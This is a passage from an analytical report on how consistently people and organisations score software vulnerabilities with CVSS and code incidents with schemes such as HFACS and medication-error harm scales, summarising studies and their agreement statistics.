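The same calculation for all eight flaws gives results from 32% to 51%, with an average of 41%. The reference scores in the table come from the NVD, except those for Acrobat and Chrome, which come from FIRST's worked examples.

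| Flaw | Reference score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | 6.1 | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored XSS | 5.4 | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| SQL injection | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server details disclosed | 5.3 | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 7.8 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Google Chrome | 8.8 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
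| Banking app | 7.4 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 6.1 | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

Correcting for chance makes the result look much worse. Two ratings drawn at random from all 784, regardless of flaw, would match 35% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for the bands is therefore only about 0.09 if they are treated as unordered categories, and 0.16 if treated as evenly spaced.

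Those values are low partly because all eight reference scores are medium or high, and alpha tends to be lower when the items are similar. But people use CVSS to distinguish medium from high. In the survey, 117 of the 196 participants used CVSS at work to decide which flaws to deal with first.

Much of the disagreement came from questions that Wunder and colleagues had not singled out. On the reflected XSS flaw, 35 people rated the damage to confidentiality High, 48 Low and 14 None, so two raters picked at random would agree only 39% of the time. These answers can move a score from medium to critical, as in the worked example.

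### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants scored four flaws, two that they had scored before and two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these people changed at least one of their two repeated severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity band. If every rating had an independent 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one. The changes had no clear direction, with 27 ratings going up and 24 going down.

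| Flaw | People who rescored it | Same band both times | Two different raters agree, main survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored XSS | 32 | 59% | 36% |
| Server details disclosed | 32 | 66% | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 56% | 50% |
| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 27 | 44% | 32% |

Participants matched their own earlier band 57% of the time, while two different people would have matched about 42% of the time on the same mix of flaws. Giving all the scoring to one analyst would therefore remove only part of the inconsistency.

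Memory probably didn't inflate the 57% by much. According to *CVSS – Follow-up Survey*, only seven of the 31 people asked said they had seen one of the repeated flaws before. However, 43% may be too high for ordinary vulnerabilities, because the researchers repeated the two weaknesses along with the XSS flaw and the file-based flaw that had divided people more the first time.

### Whether experience helps

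Wunder and colleagues found no relationship between years of using CVSS and the number of correct answers. Self-rated knowledge of the documentation and attendance at FIRST's training courses made no detectable difference either, though very few participants had taken the courses. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered seven test questions about its rules. This second result is slightly circular, since the correct answers also came from the documentation. Together, the personal factors explained only about 12% of the variation in scores.

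Two earlier experiments compared raters with an official answer. The larger was Holm and Afridi's 2015 survey of 384 people, which used CVSS version 2. According to Wunder and colleagues, each participant assessed the same three vulnerabilities and seven others drawn at random from the NVD, and 38% of the assessments fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. The equivalent figure from the 2024 data is 45%, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the NVD sorted version 2 scores into three bands instead of five, which makes a match more likely. The random draws also spread participants over some 2,000 vulnerabilities, so most of the survey measured how far participants' scores were from the NVD's, not how well participants agreed with each other. In some cases where a participant and the NVD differed, the NVD may have been wrong.

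Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, looked more closely at expertise by comparing 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None of the participants had scored with CVSS version 3 before. After the same introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities, and the researchers checked the answers against those of the expert group at FIRST that designs CVSS. They left out the Scope metric because even that group had trouble deciding on the right answer.

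Security knowledge helped, but professional experience added little to it. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that untrained students scored Attack Complexity wrong 47% of the time, compared with 35% for both security students and professionals. The exception was User Interaction, which both groups of students scored wrong 45% of the time and professionals 28%. Allodi and colleagues suggest that professionals know from practice when a user would have to open a file or dismiss a warning.

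Within the professional group, each extra year of experience was associated with lower odds of error on User Interaction and Privileges Required. But that finding rests on questionnaires from only 13 professionals, so the absence of any such effect among Wunder's 196 participants deserves more weight. The two studies are easier to reconcile on the broader point that training seems to bring people up to a certain level of accuracy, after which more years in the job don't resolve uncertainty about what the questions mean.

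### A recent experiment with CVSS 4.0

Raters agreed much more in a smaller experiment that used CVSS 4.0, which removed the Scope question. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of Google's protocol for payments made by AI agents, eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats to the protocol. They answered the 11 CVSS 4.0 questions and ten more about AI agents, such as how much autonomy or memory the attack involves. Pairs of raters reached the same severity band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha with quadratic weights was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.98.

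This isn't evidence that CVSS 4.0 alone would do as well. The bands came from a combined score that averages the CVSS score with the sum of the AI ratings, so a one-point disagreement on CVSS moves the result by only about half a point. The raters also had far more help than a general CVSS user gets. They worked through two practice examples and had a rubric written for this protocol, which included a table matching each attacker's goal to a type of damage.

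The researchers also report 0.98 for Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1. The alpha of 0.80 is probably lower because most of the threats fell into one band, as happened with the rare severe labels discussed earlier. Only eight of the 48 threats in the full catalogue ever reached "high".

### What a short description leaves out

Participants in these experiments worked quickly and alone, from a paragraph of text or less. Speed is the less serious objection, since Allodi and colleagues allowed three minutes per flaw and the CVSS users in Wunder's survey reported a median of five in their normal work. But analysts at work often know the product well and can ask a colleague. Survey respondents reported that a median of three people were involved in a real assessment, and 55% said that others always or often reviewed their scores. The experiments therefore measure one person's first judgement.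 Published scores from the NVD and CNAs need a separate test, such as the one in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Missing context mattered for some flaws. For the reflected XSS flaw, 55 of the 97 raters said they didn't know what the software did, which must have made it hard to judge how much damage an attacker could do. For the Acrobat flaw, 88 of 99 raters said they knew what the software did and 83 found the description clear, but two random raters would still have put the flaw in the same severity band only half the time. Better descriptions would probably reduce the disagreement about damage, but raters would still have to decide whether a PDF that arrives by email counts as a network attack.

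The 37% is also not an estimate for vulnerabilities in general. Wunder and colleagues chose common types of flaw, but only because experts had said people argue about them. Eight flaws are also too few to represent the whole range.

### Why analysts keep using it

In the main survey, 86% of participants agreed that CVSS scores differ depending on who calculates them. Fewer (49%) agreed that there was too much inconsistency, and 20% disagreed. Most found CVSS helpful for assessing vulnerabilities (80%) and wanted to keep using it (72%). In the follow-up, 39 of the 59 participants said that Scope often leads to problems and discussions, more than said so about any other question.

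The participants' comments help explain why they tolerate CVSS. Several valued it as a way to communicate severity to customers, and others treated the score as rough guidance to combine with other evidence. One liked the questions but disliked the scoring. Another called it the best measure the industry has, but described frequent internal discussions that sometimes ended in disagreement. One participant said that clients ask for a CVSS score because they have heard of it, even for security problems it was never suited to rate.

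## Disagreement in published vulnerability scores

Organisations that publish vulnerability scores disagree a great deal, even though they score vulnerabilities routinely and a CNA can often ask the people who wrote the software. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* compared 44,180 CVEs for which both the NVD and a CNA had published CVSS 3.1 answers by January 2025. For each CVE, the researchers counted how many of the eight answers differed, then took the median for each CNA. The median was at least one for 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), so these CNAs each differed from the NVD on at least one answer for about half or more of the CVEs that both had scored.

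That percentage gives a CNA with a few dozen CVEs the same weight as one with thousands. Counting CVEs instead gives a somewhat lower figure, 61%. The NVD and the CNA gave different scores to 26,931 of the 43,997 CVEs in the study's regressions. *Who to Trust?*, an earlier count by Baines for the security company VulnCheck, found conflicting scores for 56% of almost 25,000 CVEs.

These differences can change which flaws a company looks at first. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, that had a score of 9.9 from another organisation a week after publication. By day 30 the NVD had published its own score of 8.8. A company that preferred NVD scores and examined only the top 5% of CVEs would then have dropped the flaw from its list. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

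### Which answers differ

The table shows how often each answer differed from the NVD's, based on the study's counts for the 20 CNAs with the most CVEs. The second column of figures leaves out VulDB, a vulnerability database that disagreed with the NVD far more than most.

| Question | All 20 CNAs | Without VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 5% | 5% |
| Attack Complexity | 11% | 12% |
| Privileges Required | 18% | 13% |
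| User Interaction | 10% | 11% |
| Scope | 14% | 12% |
| Confidentiality | 26% | 17% |
| Integrity | 22% | 17% |
| Availability | 23% | 17% |

The two organisations disagreed most on the three questions about damage, whether or not VulDB is included. The study's summary also highlights Attack Complexity and User Interaction, but the organisations differed more often on Privileges Required. The summary relies partly on regressions, which show that certain types of CNA are especially likely to differ on particular answers but don't measure how often the answers differ overall.

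Published scores differed on Scope for only 14% of CVEs, whereas two participants in the experiment by Wunder and colleagues would have differed on it almost half the time. Those participants were scoring flaws that people tend to argue about. They also couldn't see each other's answers, while the second organisation to score a CVE can usually see the first score.

Individual CNAs tend to disagree with the NVD mainly on one or two questions. Intel differed on Attack Complexity for 271 of 540 CVEs, but on Attack Vector for only one. Wordfence, a security company for WordPress websites, differed on User Interaction for 957 of 2,132 CVEs and on Attack Vector for two. Oracle and the NVD differed on five answers across 335 CVEs. Random errors would be spread more evenly, so most of the disagreement probably comes from organisations consistently applying different rules.

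Some scores disagree because one of them breaks a clear rule. The User Interaction answer should be Required for cross-site scripting, as in the earlier experiment, and for cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a victim's browser into sending a request. Baines used a program to check scores for these two kinds of flaw. The answer was wrong in 1.1% of primary scores, nearly all of which came from the NVD, and in 15.0% of scores from other organisations.

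### Type of organisation and order of scoring

The study used one regression to estimate the odds that a CNA's answers would differ from the NVD's, and another to estimate the size of the gap in scores when they differed. Both models include the type of organisation, which side scored first, and the interaction between the two. The published coefficients for each type therefore describe cases in which the NVD scored first. Adding the interaction terms gives the figures for cases in which the CNA scored first.

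| Type of CNA | Odds of differing relative to other types, NVD first | Same, CNA first | Odds of differing when the CNA is first relative to when the NVD is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Security researcher | 9.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Emergency response team (CERT) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Open-source project | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| Hosted service | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.6 |

The table omits bug bounty providers, which pay for reports of flaws, because there were only four of them.

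The researchers conclude that vendors, researchers and CERTs disagree with the NVD more than other types of CNA do, though for vendors and CERTs this holds only when the NVD scores first. The study also reports that the odds of disagreement are about eight times as high when the CNA scores first, but that figure strictly applies only to CNAs that belong to none of the listed types. For vendors the ratio is 2.7, so the NVD disagrees with existing vendor scores more often than vendors disagree with existing NVD scores. This weakens the suggestion that the NVD tends to follow vendors' published scores, although it may follow vendors more than it follows open-source projects.

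Nobody assigned the scoring order at random, so these ratios don't show that going first causes disagreement. An organisation that scores second may copy the existing answers to save time, and if CNAs do this more than the NVD does, that would produce a similar pattern. Any agreement that came from copying also isn't evidence of reliability.

The study's model suggests that vendors and CERTs come closer to the NVD's scores, while researchers score well below them. The study itself reports that vendors and CERTs score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD and researchers about 1.1 points lower, but those coefficients compare each type with other CNAs. Adding them to the model's starting value of −1.48 points puts a vendor's score about 0.3 points below the NVD's and a researcher's about 2.6 points below, before a small adjustment for the length of the description. This fits what NVD analysts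 told the study team, that they may have to assume the worst when a description leaves something out. It also fits a finding by Coutinho and colleagues, which the study disputes, that the NVD generally gives higher scores than CNAs.

Neither regression explains much. Type, order, description length and the other factors account for only about 12% of the variation in the size of the gap.

### Identical descriptions from one source

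The researchers also looked for inconsistency within a single organisation. They grouped CVEs for which a CNA had published identical descriptions, then checked whether every CVE in the group had the same eight answers. Microsoft had 291 such groups, and its answers differed within 207 of them (71%). The NVD's answers differed within 160 of the same groups (55%).

CNA analysts objected that many descriptions come from templates, so matching descriptions may refer to different flaws. The researchers then required the CVEs in a group to also match on weakness type and affected product. This removed much, but not all, of the apparent inconsistency.

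| CNA | Groups matching on text, weakness and product | CNA's answers differ | NVD's answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 159 | 75 (47%) | 62 (39%) |
| CISA's data-enrichment programme | 45 | 9 (20%) | 3 (7%) |
| Cisco | 41 | 4 (10%) | 9 (22%) |

The CVEs in a group are different vulnerabilities, and two flaws of the same type in the same product can do different amounts of damage, so this check doesn't strictly measure intra-rater reliability. Zhang, Cai and colleagues ran a similar check on the NVD in *The Flaw Within* and found inconsistent scores in 528 of 2,234 groups with identical text. One group contained three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product, all described as remote code execution, with scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. When the researchers read the original advisories, they found that all three scores were right. Only the first flaw allowed remote code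 execution, and somebody had apparently pasted its description into the other two entries. Different scores for identical text can therefore come from faulty descriptions as well as inconsistent raters.

### Eight causes of disagreement

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* investigates why scores differ. The researchers sent examples to the NVD and six CNAs, sorted the replies into eight causes, and discussed these with seven more experts at a meeting of the group that maintains CVSS.

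| Cause | How it leads to different answers |
|---|---|
| Different products | A Linux distribution may switch on a protection that the original software lacks, which makes the same flaw harder to exploit there. |
| Different weakness or product records | CVEs with the same text may concern different weaknesses or products. The NVD also uses only part of the standard list of weakness types. |
| Partial explanations | CNAs tend to explain unusual answers, such as high complexity, but not ordinary ones. |
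| Human error | Somebody submits wrong or incomplete details, and the NVD scores the flaw from those. |
| Thin descriptions | The text doesn't say, for example, what access an attacker needs. |
| Unequal information | The CNA may have internal details or a working attack that the NVD has never seen. |
| Different models of risk | A flaw has an easy route and a hard one, and raters choose different routes or combine them. |
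| Ambiguous rules | The CVSS specification allows more than one reading, particularly of Attack Complexity. |

Of the causes of disagreement in the table, only human error is plainly a mistake. When products differ, two organisations can give different scores and both be right, because one rates the flaw in the original software and the other rates it in a version with extra protection. A single agreed score would then be wrong for one organisation's customers. Clearer rules could resolve disagreements from the last two causes, but the NVD would still lack information that only the vendor has.

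The NVD's audits show how unequal information can lead to different scores. One audit, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitLab Inc. as of 08/16/2025* (2025), compares GitLab's answers with the NVD's for 40 CVEs. Of the 320 answers, 245 matched (76.6%), leaving an average of almost two differences per CVE. For one flaw, GitLab rated Attack Complexity High and the NVD rated it Low, because the NVD's analyst had identified no race condition or other special obstacle. GitLab may have known of one, but the audit treats the NVD's answer as the standard either way.

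The list of causes is more useful as possible explanations than as a measure of what usually goes wrong. Thin descriptions and unequal information each apply to five of the study's 12 worked examples, and different products to only one, but the researchers picked those examples as illustrations. Most of the people they asked came from organisations with their own scores to defend, and one CNA suggested that relying on CNAs' scores might be safer. The researchers also told them in the invitation that "there is no right or wrong but just different reasons", which may have discouraged them from admitting errors.

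### The runC flaw

CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runC, is the only example in which products differ. The program runs containers, which are software packages meant to stay isolated from the rest of the computer. An attacker inside a container can use the flaw to overwrite runC and take control of the host machine. The NVD scored the flaw, as did SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, which all publish versions of Linux. The researchers also asked for scores from two analysts who had carried out the attack on Ubuntu, Canonical's version.

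All five agreed on six of the eight answers. The table shows the other two, along with the CVSS score calculated from each full set of eight.

| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Analysts who ran the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

Every score falls in the "high" band, so the scores would appear to agree completely on a dashboard that showed only bands. Red Hat and the analysts even gave the same score, although they disagree on both questions.

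SUSE and Red Hat published one description of the flaw, and the NVD and Canonical published another. Their answers on Attack Complexity split the same way. The raters may have relied on the text, but the analysts gave the same answer as Canonical, perhaps because they tested the attack on Canonical's own system. One example isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

For Privileges Required, none of the four published scores matches the answer given by the analysts who had performed the attack. The analysts chose High because the attacker needs full administrator rights inside the container. A rater who chose None could argue that those rights are supposed to give the attacker no privileges on the host machine. The analysts knew from performing the attack what access it requires, but they still had to decide whether access inside a container counts. CVSS needs a clearer rule on that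 point.

### The fall from 48% to 16%

The study's second measure suggests that disagreement has fallen sharply. It includes every CVE that a CNA scored, and counts the NVD as agreeing with all eight answers where the NVD published no score of its own. The researchers chose this approach because people who download the data often treat a missing NVD score as approval. By this measure, 48% of CNAs (139 of 288) had a median of at least one differing answer up to January 2025, compared with 16% (27 of 174) from February 2025 to March 2026. The researchers call this a notable shift towards agreement and suggest better descriptions as a possible reason.

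The assumption has a large effect even within the earlier period. The NVD had scored 44,180 of the 72,122 CVEs with a CNA score, or 61%. Treating the other 39% as agreement lowers the headline figure from 73% to 48%.

The NVD then scored a much smaller share of new CVEs. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed which scores were available 30 days after publication.

| CVEs published | NVD score available | Only another organisation's score | No usable score |
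|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 19.6% | 62.8% | 17.6% |
| January to March 2026 | 32.3% | 59.7% | 8.0% |

In the 2025 group, the NVD scored at most 24% of the CVEs that another organisation had scored, and in the 2026 group at most 35%. These limits assume that another organisation also scored every CVE the NVD scored. The study's measure would count the remaining CVEs, which had no NVD score, as agreement.

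This matters because the measure uses a median. To have a median of at least one, a CNA must differ from the NVD on about half of all its CVEs, including those the NVD never scored. With 61% coverage, it would have to differ on about 82% of the CVEs that both had scored. With 24% or 35% coverage, it couldn't reach half even if the NVD disagreed with it every time. If coverage had been the same for every CNA, the measure would have fallen to zero even if agreement had not improved. The 27 CNAs that remained above the threshold must be ones whose CVEs the NVD scored unusually often. VulDB is one of them, with a median of three differing answers in both periods.

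A snapshot at 30 days misses scores that the NVD added later. But Sonatype, a software security company, found that only 36% of 1,552 open-source CVEs from 2025 had an NVD score. Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* tracks the proportion of each month's new CVEs with an NVD severity rating, which fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026.

Statements from NIST, which runs the NVD, suggest higher coverage. NIST (2026) reported that it "enriched" nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, a record, and that until April 2026 it had provided its own severity score for all submitted CVEs. However, enrichment also covers details such as lists of affected products, and the total may include CVEs from earlier years. NIST also acknowledged a backlog dating from early 2024 it had been unable to clear, so in practice it did not score every CVE, despite its policy of doing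 so.

Reduced scoring by the NVD could therefore account for the whole fall, so the comparison can't show whether there was a real improvement. A fair test would use only CVEs with both scores, but the study reports results for those only up to January 2025. Its evidence on descriptions is also mixed. Among the CVEs in its identical-description groups, the share with descriptions of ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%, but inconsistency among descriptions of 10 to 30 words was higher after January 2025 than before.

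The test will also become harder to run because, on 15 April 2026, NIST stopped routinely scoring CVEs that already have a score from their CNA. The researchers' second measure would show almost perfect agreement on later data, simply because most CVEs will have only one rater.

### Models that learn one rater's habits

Disagreement between sources also affects software that learns to score vulnerabilities. The researchers rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts each CVSS answer from a flaw's description, and tested it separately on each CNA's scores. They removed descriptions that appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy fell across CNAs. On User Interaction, it was about 40% lower for Wordfence's CVEs than the model's developers had reported. The model did similarly badly on VulDB's answers about privileges and damage.

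Much of this drop is weak evidence about the model's quality. Wordfence and the NVD gave different User Interaction answers for 45% of the CVEs that both scored. A model that reproduced all of the NVD's answers would therefore match Wordfence's on only 55% of those CVEs. Testing it against the NVD alone would give a score of 100% and would not reveal the disagreement.

The researchers also read 100 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences between 2021 and 2025 that mentioned CVSS. They judged that differences between sources could substantially affect the results of 25 of the papers, including seven that used CVSS scores as the correct answers in an evaluation. Similarly, when a language model labels AI incidents, high accuracy against one team's labels may mean only that the model has learned how that team interprets the categories.

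### Separating the raters from the scoring system

In all these comparisons, the raters used the same questions and the same formula. Even if every rater gave identical answers, experts might still reject the score the formula produced, or a different scoring system might rank the same flaws in another order.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested the formula. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS judged the relative severity of the 66 sets of answers that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The experts judged sets of answers, not real flaws, so they had no descriptions to interpret. The researchers merged the experts' judgements by voting, then searched for scores that respected the merged judgements while staying as close as possible to the official ones.

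The official scores differed from these scores by an average of 0.13 points, and never by more than 0.40. When the researchers repeated the calculation with only 11 of the 12 experts, the largest gap averaged 0.52. A rater's choice of answer usually changes the score by far more. In the cross-site scripting example from the previous section, changing one or two answers moved the score by 0.7 to 3.2 points, and the published runC scores differ by up to 1.1 points. Most of the disagreement between published CVSS scores therefore comes from the answers, and a better formula would do little to reduce it.

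The result is less reassuring about validity. The experts maintained CVSS, and most also co-wrote the study. Voting removed their individual disagreements before the comparison, and Mell and colleagues looked for the closest possible match, so 0.13 is a minimum. They also did not test whether high-scoring flaws do more harm.

Different scoring systems disagree much more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four such systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months.

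| System | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is | Score from 0 to 10 |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | How urgently an organisation should act | One of four priority labels |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Exploitability Index | How likely exploitation is, based on the description and the product's history | Score from 0 to 10 |

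Correlation and agreement among the four scoring systems were very low, and the vulnerabilities rated most urgent also differed from system to system. Some disagreement is expected because a flaw can be devastating and still be of little interest to attackers. In that case, a high CVSS score and a low EPSS probability are both correct, and rater training would not and should not bring them together. Low agreement between EPSS and the Exploitability Index is harder to justify, because both estimate the likelihood of exploitation.

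Martinuz and Ceravolo found a similar gap on a larger scale. They ranked 38,368 CVEs from 2025 by CVSS and by EPSS, then compared the top 5% of each ranking. The two lists of 1,919 CVEs had only 268 in common. Two random lists of that size would share about 96.

Evidence from later exploitation is mixed on which system is more useful. CISA went on to list 40 of the 2025 CVEs as exploited within the following 180 days. The EPSS list had included 16 of them and the CVSS list five. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included four of 11 and the EPSS list three. Koscinski and colleagues were more critical of EPSS, because fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities they examined had received a probability above 50% before CISA listed them. That is a demanding standard for a 30-day forecast, and EPSS could fail it while still ranking vulnerabilities usefully.

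Another problem with ranking flaws by CVSS is that so many get the same score. In the 2025 data, 3,743 CVEs tied at 9.8, with only 1,678 of the CVSS list's 1,919 places available to them. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by publication date, so date rather than severity determined which of these flaws filled most of the list.

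## Reliability of incident coding in aviation and medicine

Accident investigators and hospital safety staff label events that have already happened, so their work resembles labeling AI incidents more than CVSS scoring does. Researchers in both fields have tested these labels with large groups of the people who use them.

### The four levels of HFACS

Many of the reliability tests in aviation concern the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based on James Reason's model of human error. HFACS sorts accident causes into 19 categories on four levels, from what the pilot or operator did to decisions by the organisation. For example, skipping a checklist item is an unsafe act, and the fatigue that led to it is a precondition.

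Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, tested the scheme with 125 people who had just finished a two-day HFACS workshop. Each sorted the same 95 causes, taken from real accident and incident reports. On average, two raters chose the same level 85% of the time (alpha 0.79) and the same category 69% of the time (alpha 0.67). By Krippendorff's cut-offs, the alpha for levels is just below the standard for reliable data, and the alpha for categories is barely high enough for tentative conclusions.

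| HFACS level | Alpha for the level | Categories in it | Alpha for single categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | 5 | 0.46 to 0.76 |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 0.80 | 7 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | 4 | 0.49 to 0.82 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | 3 | 0.62 to 0.80 |

The lowest figure, 0.46, was for "decision error". One of the causes raters coded was a forklift driver underestimating a container's weight, which made the forklift tip over. The description is ambiguous, because a rater could call this a bad decision or, if the driver had judged the weight by eye, a perceptual error. Other disagreements look more like slips by the raters. For example, about 11% of them filed a "mentally tired" supervisor under physical rather than mental states.

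Two weeks later, 59 of the raters sorted the causes again. They chose the same category as before 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.77. As with CVSS, much of the disagreement between people also appears when one person repeats the task.

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) conclude that HFACS is reliable in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, the peer-reviewed version. Both HFACS developers are co-authors. The design also made the task easier than normal coding, because the raters received causes already extracted from the reports. Each category had five causes, so no category was rare.

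Agreement was much lower in some other studies. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists taught themselves the scheme from a workbook. According to Ergai, the controllers agreed on the level 65% of the time and the specialists 56%, but both groups agreed on the category only about 35% of the time. Ergai also cites a study by Olsen and Shorrock in which 11 raters used an Australian military version of HFACS to code whole accident reports. They agreed on about 40% of categories. When four of them repeated the task months later, they matched their own earlier answers less than half the time. Raters who start from a whole report have to find the causes before they can classify them, and two people may find different ones.

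### Agreement on what did not cause the accident

The US Department of Defense added 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes, beneath the main categories. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, had 123 naval aviators use them during their training as safety officers. Each read a summary of one real aeroplane or helicopter accident and marked every code they thought applied.

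O'Connor measured agreement on each code with a coefficient that works like Finn's in the CVSS experiment. For a yes-or-no code, leaving aside a small correction for sample size, it is:

rwg = 1 − 4 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of raters who chose the code. The coefficient is 0 if they split evenly and 1 if they all choose the code or all reject it. O'Connor counted 0.6 or more as substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of raters to make the same choice.

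Seven codes for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident were each chosen by at least half of the raters, but none of these 17 reached the 0.6 threshold. Of the codes that most raters rejected, 72% reached it for the aeroplane and 88% for the helicopter. The threshold is strict, since "command oversight inadequate" missed it even though 88% of raters chose that code. But most of the 17 codes fell well short of it, and several were chosen by only 50% to 60% of raters.

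Coders can easily reject the 35 codes for weather, equipment failure and illness when an accident plainly involved none of these. Choosing between overlapping codes is harder. For example, the official definition of "complacency" includes "an attitude of overconfidence", but "overconfidence" is also a separate code.

Two experts also coded both accidents and settled on 47 codes in total. The aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on 15 of these codes and significantly less often than chance on 17. The aviators also agreed with the experts more often than chance on almost all the codes that the experts rejected.

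An average over all the codes can hide this pattern. In a later study by O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, 22 officers coded an interview with somebody involved in an aviation incident. Their mean kappa was 0.75, but this included high agreement on factors that had not contributed to the incident.

### Two readings of the same studies

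Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Reliability was higher when users had more training and when they kept closer to the original scheme.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability. By Burnham's count, five of the other six found the scheme unreliable, and the sixth had only two raters. Three of the five were O'Connor's nanocode studies, which the review had listed as reliable because of their overall averages. In a reply printed with the letter, Shappell wrote that "nanocodes are not HFACS" and that the review concerned the scheme's four levels and 19 categories.

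Shappell is right that the unreliability of the 147 nanocodes doesn't show that the 19 categories are unreliable too. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues found a kappa of 0.68 when three trained analysts used HFACS to classify 1,137 disruptions in a trauma centre, which is close to Ergai's figure for categories. But Burnham's complaint is fair for anyone who has to use the nanocodes. A chart of accident causes counts only the codes that raters chose, so an average that comes mostly from codes they correctly rejected gives little reason to trust the chart.

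The Air Force stopped coding two classes of ground accident in October 2015 because, according to Burnham, the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable. The department kept the scheme and revised it, most recently in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022).

### A taxonomy tested before rollout

Researchers in Australia tested a taxonomy for accidents on led outdoor activities, such as kayaking and rock climbing, before organisations began to use it. Activity providers were to code their own incidents and pool the results. For *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues sent a prototype to people who handled risk for such organisations. Fourteen of them coded ten one-page incident reports. The prototype had ten broad categories, such as "equipment" and "instructor", divided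 into 54 narrower ones and then 325 specific causes.

The researchers used the same coefficient as O'Connor but left out codes that nobody had chosen, so that unanimous rejections wouldn't inflate the result. It averaged 0.44 for the broad categories and 0.37 for the middle level. It was higher, at 0.51, for the specific causes of the first incident, even though the raters used 81 different codes for that incident and on average only 17% of them chose each code. The coefficient counts agreement in rejecting a code as well as in choosing it, so a code that only one of 14 raters chooses scores 0.71.

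Some raters used several codes for a single fact. One entered "helmet not worn" under four codes, including failure to use equipment and failure to follow procedures. Others added causes that weren't in the reports. One argued, perhaps reasonably, that the sector had no enforceable standards, and so blamed government and regulators for all ten incidents. Many raters said that each incident took more than an hour to code, when the researchers had expected 20 minutes.

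Goode and colleagues concluded that the third level was too unwieldy and the first too broad to help anyone prevent accidents, since a manager who knows that "equipment" played a part in 1,000 incidents still doesn't know what to change. The later scheme in Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, has two levels. The researchers needed only 14 volunteers and ten reports to find these problems. If they had found them after the rollout, providers would already have been sending in data that nobody could safely combine.

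### Scales for harm to patients

Hospitals rate how badly an error or accident harmed the patient. One common scale is the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It runs from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error linked to the patient's death (*Medication Errors in Psychiatric Hospitals*). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a shorter Harm Scale, with five levels from no harm to death in version 1.2.

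In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a medication error database rated 27 scenarios on the NCC MERP index. Kappa was 0.61, whether raters used the index alone or with a paper or computer decision aid. The 95% interval was wide (0.41 to 0.81), probably because there were many raters but few scenarios.

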